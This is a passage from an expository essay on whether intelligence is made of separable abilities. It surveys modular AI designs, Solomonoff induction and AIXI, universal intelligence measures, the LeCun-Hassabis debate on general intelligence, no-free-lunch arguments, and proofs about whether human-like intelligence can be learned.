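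Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported a broader result in *Nature* in 2025. Their system, Dreamer, has a world model, a critic and an actor, and trains the actor on sequences that the world model generates. With the same settings, it learned more than 150 tasks, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds "world-action models" on JEPA-style summaries.

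### Who draws the boundaries

The main objection to all these designs is that a person chose the boundaries between the modules and may have chosen wrongly. (Richard Sutton has a broader argument against building in structure at all.) Thurstone's list of abilities shows how easily this happens. It included deduction, as almost anyone's list would, but the factor did not hold up in repeated studies. By 1941 Thurstone and Thurstone had dropped it from their planned tests and called their first interpretation of it erroneous. They also warned that even verbal comprehension, one of their clearest abilities, could almost certainly be divided further.

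LeCun has an answer to part of this. All of his modules are differentiable and many are trainable, so the designer only assigns each module a job, and the module learns how to do it through training. An error in the final action can lead to corrections in perception or in the world model. The modules are therefore much less sharply separated than Minsky's agents or hand-written rules.

Dividing intelligence into jobs helps if the list of jobs is right and only the details are uncertain. It helps less if a job is missing, or if most of the difficulty lies in one module. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" of the modules and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals, which is a large part of planning. In *V-JEPA 2*, a person supplies the goal image.

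Softer boundaries also make it harder to build and replace modules one at a time. If error signals pass through every module during training, each one adapts to the quirks of the others, and an engineer who swaps in a better world model may find that the old actor no longer works with it. Meta's researchers reduced this problem by training in stages, first on video and then on robot data.

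## The case for one objective from which the abilities follow

An engineer who worries about dividing a system into the wrong modules can instead train the whole system on one objective, such as predicting what comes next or collecting reward. She expects planning, reasoning and other abilities to develop because the system needs them to meet that objective. Supporters of this approach make a mathematical argument, that one short formula describes ideal intelligence, and a practical one, that training towards a single objective is enough to produce the abilities.

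### How to score a prediction

A system can only be trained to predict if there is some way to score its predictions, and the obvious way fails. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue, and earns whatever probability he gave to the right answer. If he reports 80%, he earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. If he claims to be certain he earns 0.8, so the score teaches him to exaggerate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use this example in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (They put the honest average at 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 from the days when the sky isn't blue.)

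A logarithmic score removes the temptation. The penalty in bits is −log₂ of the probability he gave to what happened, so it is 1 bit for 50% and 2 bits for 25%. If he believes 80% and reports it, his average penalty is now 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. Reporting 90% raises the average to 0.79, and if he claims certainty, the penalty is infinite the first time he is wrong. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected penalty of −*p* log₂ *q* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* = *p*.

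Some other scores, such as the squared error, also reward honest forecasts. But with the logarithmic score, the total penalty stays the same however a question is divided up. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a blue sky and 90% to dry ground when the sky is blue, which amounts to giving 72% to both together. If both turn out true, the separate penalties are 0.32 and 0.15 bits, which add up to 0.47, the penalty for 72%. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, only the logarithm has both properties. They infer that good predictors with the same information will tend to agree, since their predictions are checked against the same reality.

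Developers train large language models with the same penalty, measured in different units. It doesn't depend on how much the thing being predicted matters, so a wrong guess about a leaf adds as much to the penalty as an equally wrong guess about a car.

### Prediction as compression

The penalty in bits is also the length of a compressed file. *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024) illustrates arithmetic coding, the compression method, with messages in two letters, where A has probability 0.8 and B has 0.2. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the first 80% of it to A and the rest to B. It keeps the part assigned to the message's first letter, then divides that part in the same proportions for the next letter, and so on. The message AAA gets the interval from 0 to 0.512, AAB gets 0.512 to 0.64, and BBB gets 0.992 to 1.

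The coder then sends enough binary digits to pick out a stretch inside the interval, so likely messages get shorter codes than unlikely ones. AAA takes one digit (0), AAB takes four (1001) and BBB takes seven (1111111). A coder that made no predictions would need three digits for each message.

Rounding adds at most about two bits to a whole message, so it hardly matters in a long one. A message with 800 As and 200 Bs takes about 722 bits if the coder predicts A at 80%, 854 bits at 60%, and 1,000 at 50%. Conversely, we can read a code of *L* bits as a prediction that gives the message probability 2^(−*L*). Good prediction and short description are therefore the same thing. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes this point for language models, where the compressed length depends almost entirely on how well the model predicts the text.

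Because of this equivalence, compression can test how far a predictor's skill carries over to new kinds of material. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) used Chinchilla, a text model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, to compress pictures and recorded speech. Chinchilla reduced patches of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the standard PNG format, and speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. These figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, though anyone decompressing the files also needs the model.

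### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the Dartmouth workshop, did count the program. In the early 1960s he worked out how to predict a sequence without knowing what kind of process produces it. His method considers every program that a universal computer (one that can run any program) could run, and keeps those whose output begins with the data so far. Each program *p* of length ℓ(*p*) bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so every extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. The total weight for data *x* is

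M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(*x*1) ÷ (M(*x*0) + M(*x*1)).

Suppose the data are 010101 and only three programs fit. A 5-bit program repeats 01 forever. An 8-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s, and a 9-bit program prints 0101010 and then only 0s. Their weights are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/512, or 16, 2 and 1 parts out of 19. The 5-bit and 9-bit programs both continue with 0, so the probability of a 0 is 17/19, or 89%. If a 0 comes, the 8-bit program no longer fits, and the probability that a 1 follows is 16/17, or 94%.

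Intelligence tests also rely on Occam's razor. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, and gives 58 next. People who answer 10 prefer the simpler rule. Solomonoff's predictor also gives the simpler rule more weight, but keeps the other with a small weight in case it turns out to be right.

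Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the data. It always fits the data, so M(*x*) never falls below 2^(−1000), and the predictor's total penalty never exceeds 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 50% or less, its penalty grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

If the process is partly random, the predictor's probabilities still converge on the true ones, provided some program can compute the true ones. Sometimes only part of the data is predictable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, where every second bit repeats the one before. Earlier researchers had shown that the error on the repeated bits shrinks to zero. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns of this general kind, the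 errors shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, although the sum of their squares is finite.

The main weakness is that program length depends on the programming language. A language with a very short command for "print 01 three times and then only 1s" would favour the odd continuation. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length, the length of a translator, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. That is true, but nobody has a neutral test of which languages are reasonable, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice of language can make the guaranteed limit on errors arbitrarily large.

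### From predicting to acting

A predictor only watches. Marcus Hutter wanted an agent that also acts, and in 2000 he added actions and rewards to Solomonoff's theory. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the result, which he calls AIXI. In each cycle *k* the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. This goes on until cycle *m*. The agent chooses its action by the rule

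aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over, and argmax means the action that gives the largest value.

| Part of the rule | What it does | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) | Adds the weights of all programs q that would turn these actions into these percepts, past and future | Prediction |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | Adds up the reward in each possible future | Goal |
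| Σ(xₖ) … Σ(xₘ) | Averages over what might happen | Planning |
| max(aₖ) … max(aₘ) | Takes the best action at each step | Planning |

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and the left one always gives a reward of 0.6. Two programs fit everything the agent has seen so far. Under a 4-bit program, the right lever always gives 1, and under a 3-bit program it always gives nothing. The programs have weights 1/16 and 1/8, so the agent predicts a one in three chance that the right lever gives a reward. With one pull left, it should choose the left lever, because 0.6 is more than the 0.33 it can expect from the right. With ten pulls left, the left lever would give 6.0 in total. But if the agent tries the right lever first, and switches to the left if it gets nothing, it can expect 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 9 × 0.6 = 6.9. The prediction is the same in both cases, and trying the right lever becomes worthwhile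 only because more pulls remain.

AIXI therefore explores without a separate instruction to do so. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, stress that it explores only while it expects the information to be useful. The equation has no separate term for reasoning either, because an agent that can run every program doesn't need to work through a problem in steps.

Prediction and planning remain distinct terms in AIXI's equation. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making. Hutter also wrote that active systems "cannot be reduced to induction systems". Genewein and colleagues later qualified this, citing results that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. But the prediction term does not determine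 which goal AIXI should pursue, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to goals other than reward.

The guarantees also get much weaker once the system acts. Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal but called this a claim, and showed that no agent can learn to do as well as possible in every environment. A badly chosen weighting can be disastrous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Hutter. Under this prior, the agent starts out nearly sure that it will never receive another reward if it departs from some arbitrary routine, so it sticks to the routine and never finds out that it was wrong. A passive predictor would recover from such a mistaken belief, because it receives the evidence whatever it believes.

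### One number for intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to measure intelligence instead of producing it. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and it is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The same expected reward therefore counts 1,024 times as much in a 10-bit environment as in a 20-bit one.

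A specialized system scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers modified it. Its perfect score in one complicated environment would add almost nothing to its total.

Unlike the psychologists' general factor, *g*, which describes a population, Υ would apply to a single machine even if no other existed. Because Υ is defined as an average, an agent with one general ability and an agent with a thousand separate ones could have the same Υ. The existence of the measure therefore doesn't show whether abilities are separable.

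The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify them. Preferring simple explanations is a sensible way to guess which environment one is in, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments matters more. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in our world.

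### What it costs that nobody can compute these things

To find the shortest program that prints some data, we would have to run all the shorter ones. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for determining which. We can find ever shorter programs, but in general we can't know that the latest is the shortest. Nobody can therefore calculate a machine's Υ exactly or run AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

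He did design a version that a computer could run, by limiting programs to a length of ℓ bits and a running time of *t*. But its computing time grows as *t* × 2^ℓ. A limit of 300 bits, about the length of 38 typed characters, would multiply the time by 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues found a more practical approximation of AIXI, which learned to play a simplified Pac-Man. It used one algorithm for prediction and another for search, so it does have separate parts.

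Another problem is that AIXI only considers computable environments but is not computable itself. So it can't represent itself as part of the world it acts in, or consider another agent like itself. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory deals with both problems.

Limits on computation do the most damage to the argument that one objective makes separate abilities unnecessary. AIXI needs no special skill at language or arithmetic because it tries every program. A real machine has to choose a few explanations to consider and a few plans to test, and shortcuts that work well for understanding a sentence may be useless for moving an arm. The machine might therefore need separate abilities in the form of these shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't immediately enough to build a modern engine.

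### Beliefs, goals and kinds of work

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument that separates beliefs from goals without assuming unlimited computing power. They considered someone choosing between gambles. They assumed that she can compare any two, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. (Otherwise she might pay a little for each swap and end up with the gamble she started with.) They also assumed that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't reverse her preference, and that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than the others. They proved that she must then choose as if she had given each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the gamble with the highest average utility.

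A driver wants to catch a train. Catching it has a utility of 1, and not travelling has a utility of 0. She could instead book a later train, which she finds as good as a 70% chance of the first train and a 30% chance of no trip, so it has a utility of 0.7. She should try for the first train on an ordinary night, when she has a 75% chance of catching it, but book the later one on a match night, when traffic lowers that chance to 50%. A second driver who agrees about the traffic but gives the later train a utility of 0.9 should book it on both nights. Either driver could be wrong about her chances of catching the train, but neither is mistaken in how she values the outcomes.

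Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended their argument to people who must estimate the probabilities themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on results of this kind to divide intelligence into prediction and "steering", their word for planning and acting towards some outcome. Predictions become more alike as predictors improve, but people who are equally good at steering can pursue opposite outcomes, as two opposing generals might.

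They describe prediction and steering as kinds of work, not parts. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles all turn other energy into motion, though their insides have little in common. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, but neither works like a brain. The two kinds of work also depend on each other. A scientist who wants better predictions has to plan experiments and decide what to think about next, which is steering. On this view, intelligence can be divided by function, but its mechanism could be almost anything.

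The theorem alone can't show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense. As Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018, any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that the system is good at some difficult task, which is plausible for the machines they have in mind.

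### Training towards a single objective

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power, such as search and learning, have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He thought the contents of minds, including how people think about space and objects, were far too complex for researchers to write down. He wanted researchers to build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things for itself. If he is right, a set of modules chosen by a designer is likely to become an obstacle.

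Genewein and colleagues connect this to the idea that search is central to intelligence, so that more computing means more intelligence. They object that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs have come from finding shortcuts that make search more efficient. Sutton could accept this objection where the machine learns the shortcuts itself, but it counts against his view where people supply them.

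David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a squirrel whose only objective is to get food. It has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for winter, and it may have to mislead other squirrels about its stores. An engineer who set a separate objective for each of these abilities would then have to work out how to combine them, whereas the squirrel's abilities fit together because they all serve the objective of getting food.

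Others give prediction the same role. When a network has to predict what follows "417 × 23 =" in a text, knowing only that the answer has four digits leaves 9,000 possibilities and a loss of about 13 bits, while a network that can multiply has almost no loss. Training on prediction therefore rewards learning arithmetic, even though arithmetic isn't specified as a goal. Genewein and colleagues argue that training on internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's ideal. They would still expect to add planning on top, and they call it an open question how far current models have implicitly learned to make decisions.

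Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further than they do. *Is AI really 'intelligent'?* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026), a review of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, quotes him as saying that prediction "may be the whole story". He includes bacteria, which predict events that affect their survival. He also describes an experiment in which his team repeatedly joined random pairs of short computer tapes, ran them and separated them again. After about five million rounds, programs that copy themselves took over. This is good evidence that function can arise without a designer, but it takes a further argument to show that copying is a form of prediction.

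### Which reward, and which environment

Whether a squirrel needs all those abilities depends on its surroundings. In a cage with a lever that delivers food, it can get the maximum reward by pressing the lever, and it will learn little else. Richer surroundings don't necessarily require more abilities. Legg and Hutter describe an environment full of complicated relationships in which every action earns the maximum reward, so even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly.

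Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argued that in a world as complex as ours, even a trivial reward could call for general intelligence. For example, an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually start a company to collect as many as possible. This is a reasonable description of the best possible pebble collector, but it is less convincing as an account of what training would produce, since an agent that learns by trial and error may settle for walking up and down the beach. They offered no guarantee of how quickly an agent would learn.

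Some goals are also hard to express as a reward. David Abel and colleagues showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks have no suitable reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot must go either left at every junction or right at every junction. If each junction rewards both directions equally, a robot that alternates earns as much as one that follows the rule. If any junction rewards one direction more, at least one permitted route no longer earns the most. A reward that also depends on the robot's past choices would solve this, but the designer has to think of including them. Hutter acknowledged in 2003 that, except in special cases, people know neither the goal nor the environment in advance.

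Prediction has the same difficulty with its training data. If only one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, learning to multiply reduces the prediction loss by 13 bits per million tokens, and using the same capacity for spelling may reduce it more. The choice of text then partly determines which abilities the network learns, as the list of modules did in LeCun's design.

A single objective also doesn't imply a single mechanism. Natural selection favours traits that leave more offspring, and it produced brains in which damage can take away memory but leave reasoning intact. Someone who accepts everything in *Reward is enough* can still expect separate parts in a trained machine.

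### What a prediction is for

Suppose a network learns to predict beginners' chess moves. In one position, 60% of beginners make the same blunder and 5% find the winning move. An accurate predictor gives the blunder a probability of 60%, and it will lose if it plays the most likely move. Training it longer on the same games won't help, because the prediction is already correct. Someone has to use the network differently, for example by asking which move usually comes before a win, or by searching ahead for a winning move. For the same reason, a model that predicts human text extremely well may still need further training before it gives the best answer it can.

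*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) makes this objection to definitions of intelligence as predictive ability. Chen compares six kinds of definition and finds the predictive one strong on explanation and testing, but unable to account for how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. He therefore adds a second ability, "gainability", the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Chen wants one definition that covers both people and machines, and he too ends up with two abilities. Gainability is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares call steering.

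## The case against general intelligence as something to build

LeCun designed a machine with six modules, but he doesn't expect it to have general intelligence, because he doesn't think anything has it. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense. He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, he said we are bad at chess because we can't remember enough positions to explore the possible moves.

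Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his argument, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he thought that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, computers that can run any program, and so could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess.

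LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They take universal intelligence to mean acting well in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses it, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task. They argue that people have neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

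A brain can indeed learn to answer only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Consider yes-or-no questions about pictures made of 100 black or white squares. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such pictures, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and each way of labelling them all "yes" or "no" is a different question, so there are 2 to the power of 1.3 × 10³⁰ questions. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by a 32-bit number, has at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ settings, so it can represent almost none of these questions. But nearly all of them have answers that follow no pattern, and nobody needs to be able to learn those.

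Hassabis's definition has the opposite problem of being too easy to satisfy. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, so meeting that condition can't be what makes a brain intelligent. Nobody can test what a brain would learn with unlimited memory either. The two sides seem to agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about which tasks "general" should cover.

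### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that truly general intelligence is impossible to build. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for methods of optimisation. In an earlier version for learning, Wolpert proved that every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when its results are averaged over all possible problems.

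Suppose mushrooms can be red or brown, spotted or plain, and tall or short. That makes eight kinds, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into poisonous and safe. A learner knows whether each of six kinds is poisonous. All the red ones are, and all the brown ones are safe. One red kind and one brown kind remain, and each could be poisonous or safe, so there are four possibilities. If the learner trusts colour, she gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. If all four cases are equally likely, she averages one right out of two. She would do just as well by betting against colour or tossing a coin.

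The theorem depends on the four cases being equally likely. If the colour rule has a probability of one half and the other three cases share the rest equally, trusting colour gets 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1.33 right on average, and betting against it gets 0.67. Solomonoff's predictor relies on this kind of advantage when it gives shorter programs more weight. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the no-free-lunch theorems alongside results on "free lunches" in continuous spaces and in coevolution, where candidate solutions compete with one another.

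The theorem rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, including those without any pattern, but not one that is good at all the problems people actually face. Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions that cover everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's. But Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't weight all environments equally, since simpler ones count for more.

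Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument about resources. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This would be decisive if the system had to learn every task from scratch, but some skills carry over, as reading does to law, medicine and cooking. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but point out that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity. How much structure real tasks share is an empirical question.

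Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. They doubt that a machine built both to do this and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either. A single model that equalled both specialists, with no more data or computing power than the two had combined, would be evidence against their view. However, they allow that a general system might succeed by specialising internally, for example by sending different requests to different parts of the network. To refute them, researchers would therefore also have to show that the same parts of the network did both jobs.

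The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the field's goal. A system with this intelligence could adapt to exceed people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. The paper proposes measuring it by how fast a system learns, but doesn't define "useful". The goal is surprisingly broad for a paper that favours specialisation, because a machine that could quickly learn any human task is close to what many people mean by general intelligence, and learning quickly is part of Gottfredson's definition. The paper makes a better case against expecting one system to be good at everything at once than against a general ability to learn.

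### Skill without a list of abilities

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of intelligence is know-how, which people can't turn into a set of facts and rules. An experienced driver changes gear when it feels right, but an instructor may tell a learner to change gear at a certain speed. That rule fails on a steep hill, so the learner needs another rule for hills, another for icy hills, and some way of telling which rule applies.

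In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a test of this idea. The chess master Julio Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second, and he still more than held his own. The result fits the claim that an expert often sees a good move without reasoning his way to it, though one player is not much evidence and five seconds a move is too fast for the best chess.

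Dreyfus's argument works better against hand-written rules, such as those of Minsky's agents, than against machines in general. A neural network can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported one that played fast online chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, though it had learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess program that does search. A program made only of explicit rules that matched skilled people at something open-ended, such as driving through an unfamiliar town, would be evidence against Dreyfus.

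In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot does better to look at the world again whenever it needs to know something than to rely on an internal model. His group's robot Herbert wandered around offices at MIT collecting empty drink cans, though no part of it contained a plan for fetching one. One behaviour drove the robot until it faced a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when it sensed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers.

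Brooks divided intelligence by activity, without separate components for prediction, planning and reasoning. Each of his layers connects sensors to movement and does something useful on its own, such as avoiding obstacles, and an engineer can add another on top. This approach is less convincing when a robot has to act on things it can't sense yet. The driver who avoids the motorway on match nights has to decide before she can see the traffic. Brooks would be wrong about ordinary physical tasks if robots with internal models clearly did better than equally well-engineered robots without such models at those tasks. Meta's robot arms, which planned with a learned world model, are a small step towards such a result.

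Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, questions whether intelligence can be separated from the rest of a person. Her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four fallacies, one of which is that intelligence is all in the brain. She draws on research that connects thinking with the body, emotions and culture, and doubts that anyone could extract pure rationality from these and give it whatever goals they like. If she is right, prediction and steering are much less distinct in people than in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

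A machine with no body or emotions would be evidence against Mitchell's view if it handled unfamiliar physical and social situations as reliably as people do. Language models are an awkward test because they have no bodies but learn from text written by people who have them.

### Whether learning to be human-like is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like intelligence by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that does what she wants exists.

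She has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation *s*, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do there, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If people might do two of eight possible things, a random choice is human-like 25% of the time, and the program's choice only has to be human-like slightly more often. The margin ε may shrink as the description of a situation gets longer, but no faster than 1 ÷ nᵈ, where *n* is the description's length and *d* is some fixed number. The method is also allowed to fail most of the time.

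van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable by connecting it to another problem. In that problem, someone receives samples of questions with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable. But suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method. Anyone could feed it the samples, test the resulting program on new ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, the first case would be true, and otherwise the second. Her method would thus solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, so it can't exist.

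"Intractable" here means NP-hard. Roughly, an efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. For *n* = 100, an efficient method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while an inefficient one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if engineers could efficiently build the parts of intelligence and put them together, they would have an efficient way to build the whole, which contradicts the theorem. So if the theorem holds, at least one of the two steps must be intractable. They think building language, reasoning or perception alone is also intractable, because each has to deal with an unlimited range of situations.

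*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out what looks like a serious gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is much more orderly than many such sources. People who play chess, for instance, follow the rules. Some sources are unlearnable, such as a cryptographic function that scrambles its input, but nobody has shown that people behave like one. Human behaviour may be learnable even if some sources are not, just as a particular sudoku can be easy even though very large sudokus are intractable in general.

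Guerzhoy also points out that replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, wouldn't change the mathematics. The proof would then show that computers can't learn to classify those pictures, though they have done so since 2012. It would also show that computers can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof, based on the claim that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones. He replies that people have limited working memory and would need to write down the intermediate steps. Learning may become easier if the data include those steps, and the problem may become artificial if they don't, like predicting coded messages without the secret key. He concludes that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that human behaviour is unlearnable, but he does not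 claim to have proved that it is learnable.

His objection seems right, and Goldfeder and colleagues unintentionally support it, because if human intelligence is as specialised as they think, human behaviour is very far from arbitrary. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) also treats the proof as flawed, but it cites Guerzhoy for this, so it adds little independent support. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects more broadly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because it mainly concerns deterministic, fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. This objection is weaker here because van Rooij and colleagues allow random methods and very rough solutions.

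Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will always show AI systems behaving very differently from people. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues reported that a language model trained on over ten million choices from psychology experiments predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in nearly every experiment. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that these experiments involve simple situations, where they accept that learning may succeed. Stronger evidence against their view would be predictions that stayed well above chance as situations became more complex, without an explosion in the data and computing power required, although no finite number of tests could refute their theorem, which covers situations of unlimited complexity.

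### Measuring generality instead

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should stop testing AI systems for intelligence and measure only how broadly they perform. It rejects realism, its term for the assumption that success on many tasks comes from one underlying property. It also rejects the assumption that some fixed set of tasks will always represent intelligence. As evidence, it shows that language models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, follow a different pattern from their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This evidence is fairly weak, because voters may also reward a pleasant style.

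Dhar and colleagues define generality as a system's average performance over some distribution of tasks. Someone has to choose the distribution, and a different choice could reverse the ranking of two systems. Because averages can hide large differences, they add a second measure based on difficulty. Suppose ten tasks have difficulties from 1 to 10. One system solves tasks 1 to 5, and another solves only the odd-numbered ones, so both average 50%. The second measure is 1 divided by how widely a system's successes are spread around their average difficulty. The first system gets 1 ÷ √10 = 0.32 and the second gets 1 ÷ √40 = 0.16. The first system's higher score makes sense if a general system should not fail at easy tasks.

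However, a system that solves all ten tasks gets 1 ÷ √82.5 = 0.11, the lowest score of the three. Solving hard tasks as well as easy ones lowers a system's score, so the formula can't replace intelligence as a measure of progress without a correction for how much the system can do.

They give practical advice nearly opposite to that of Goldfeder and colleagues, because they expect narrow systems to break when tasks change and so regard generality as necessary for reliability. Like Thomson, they think scores can correlate because tasks make overlapping demands. They accept that intelligence might exist, but think it adds nothing useful to an evaluation. They would be wrong about this if a single underlying score, estimated from a few tasks, predicted performance on very different new tasks better than a plain average of the same results.

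## Whether correlated human scores show a single mechanism

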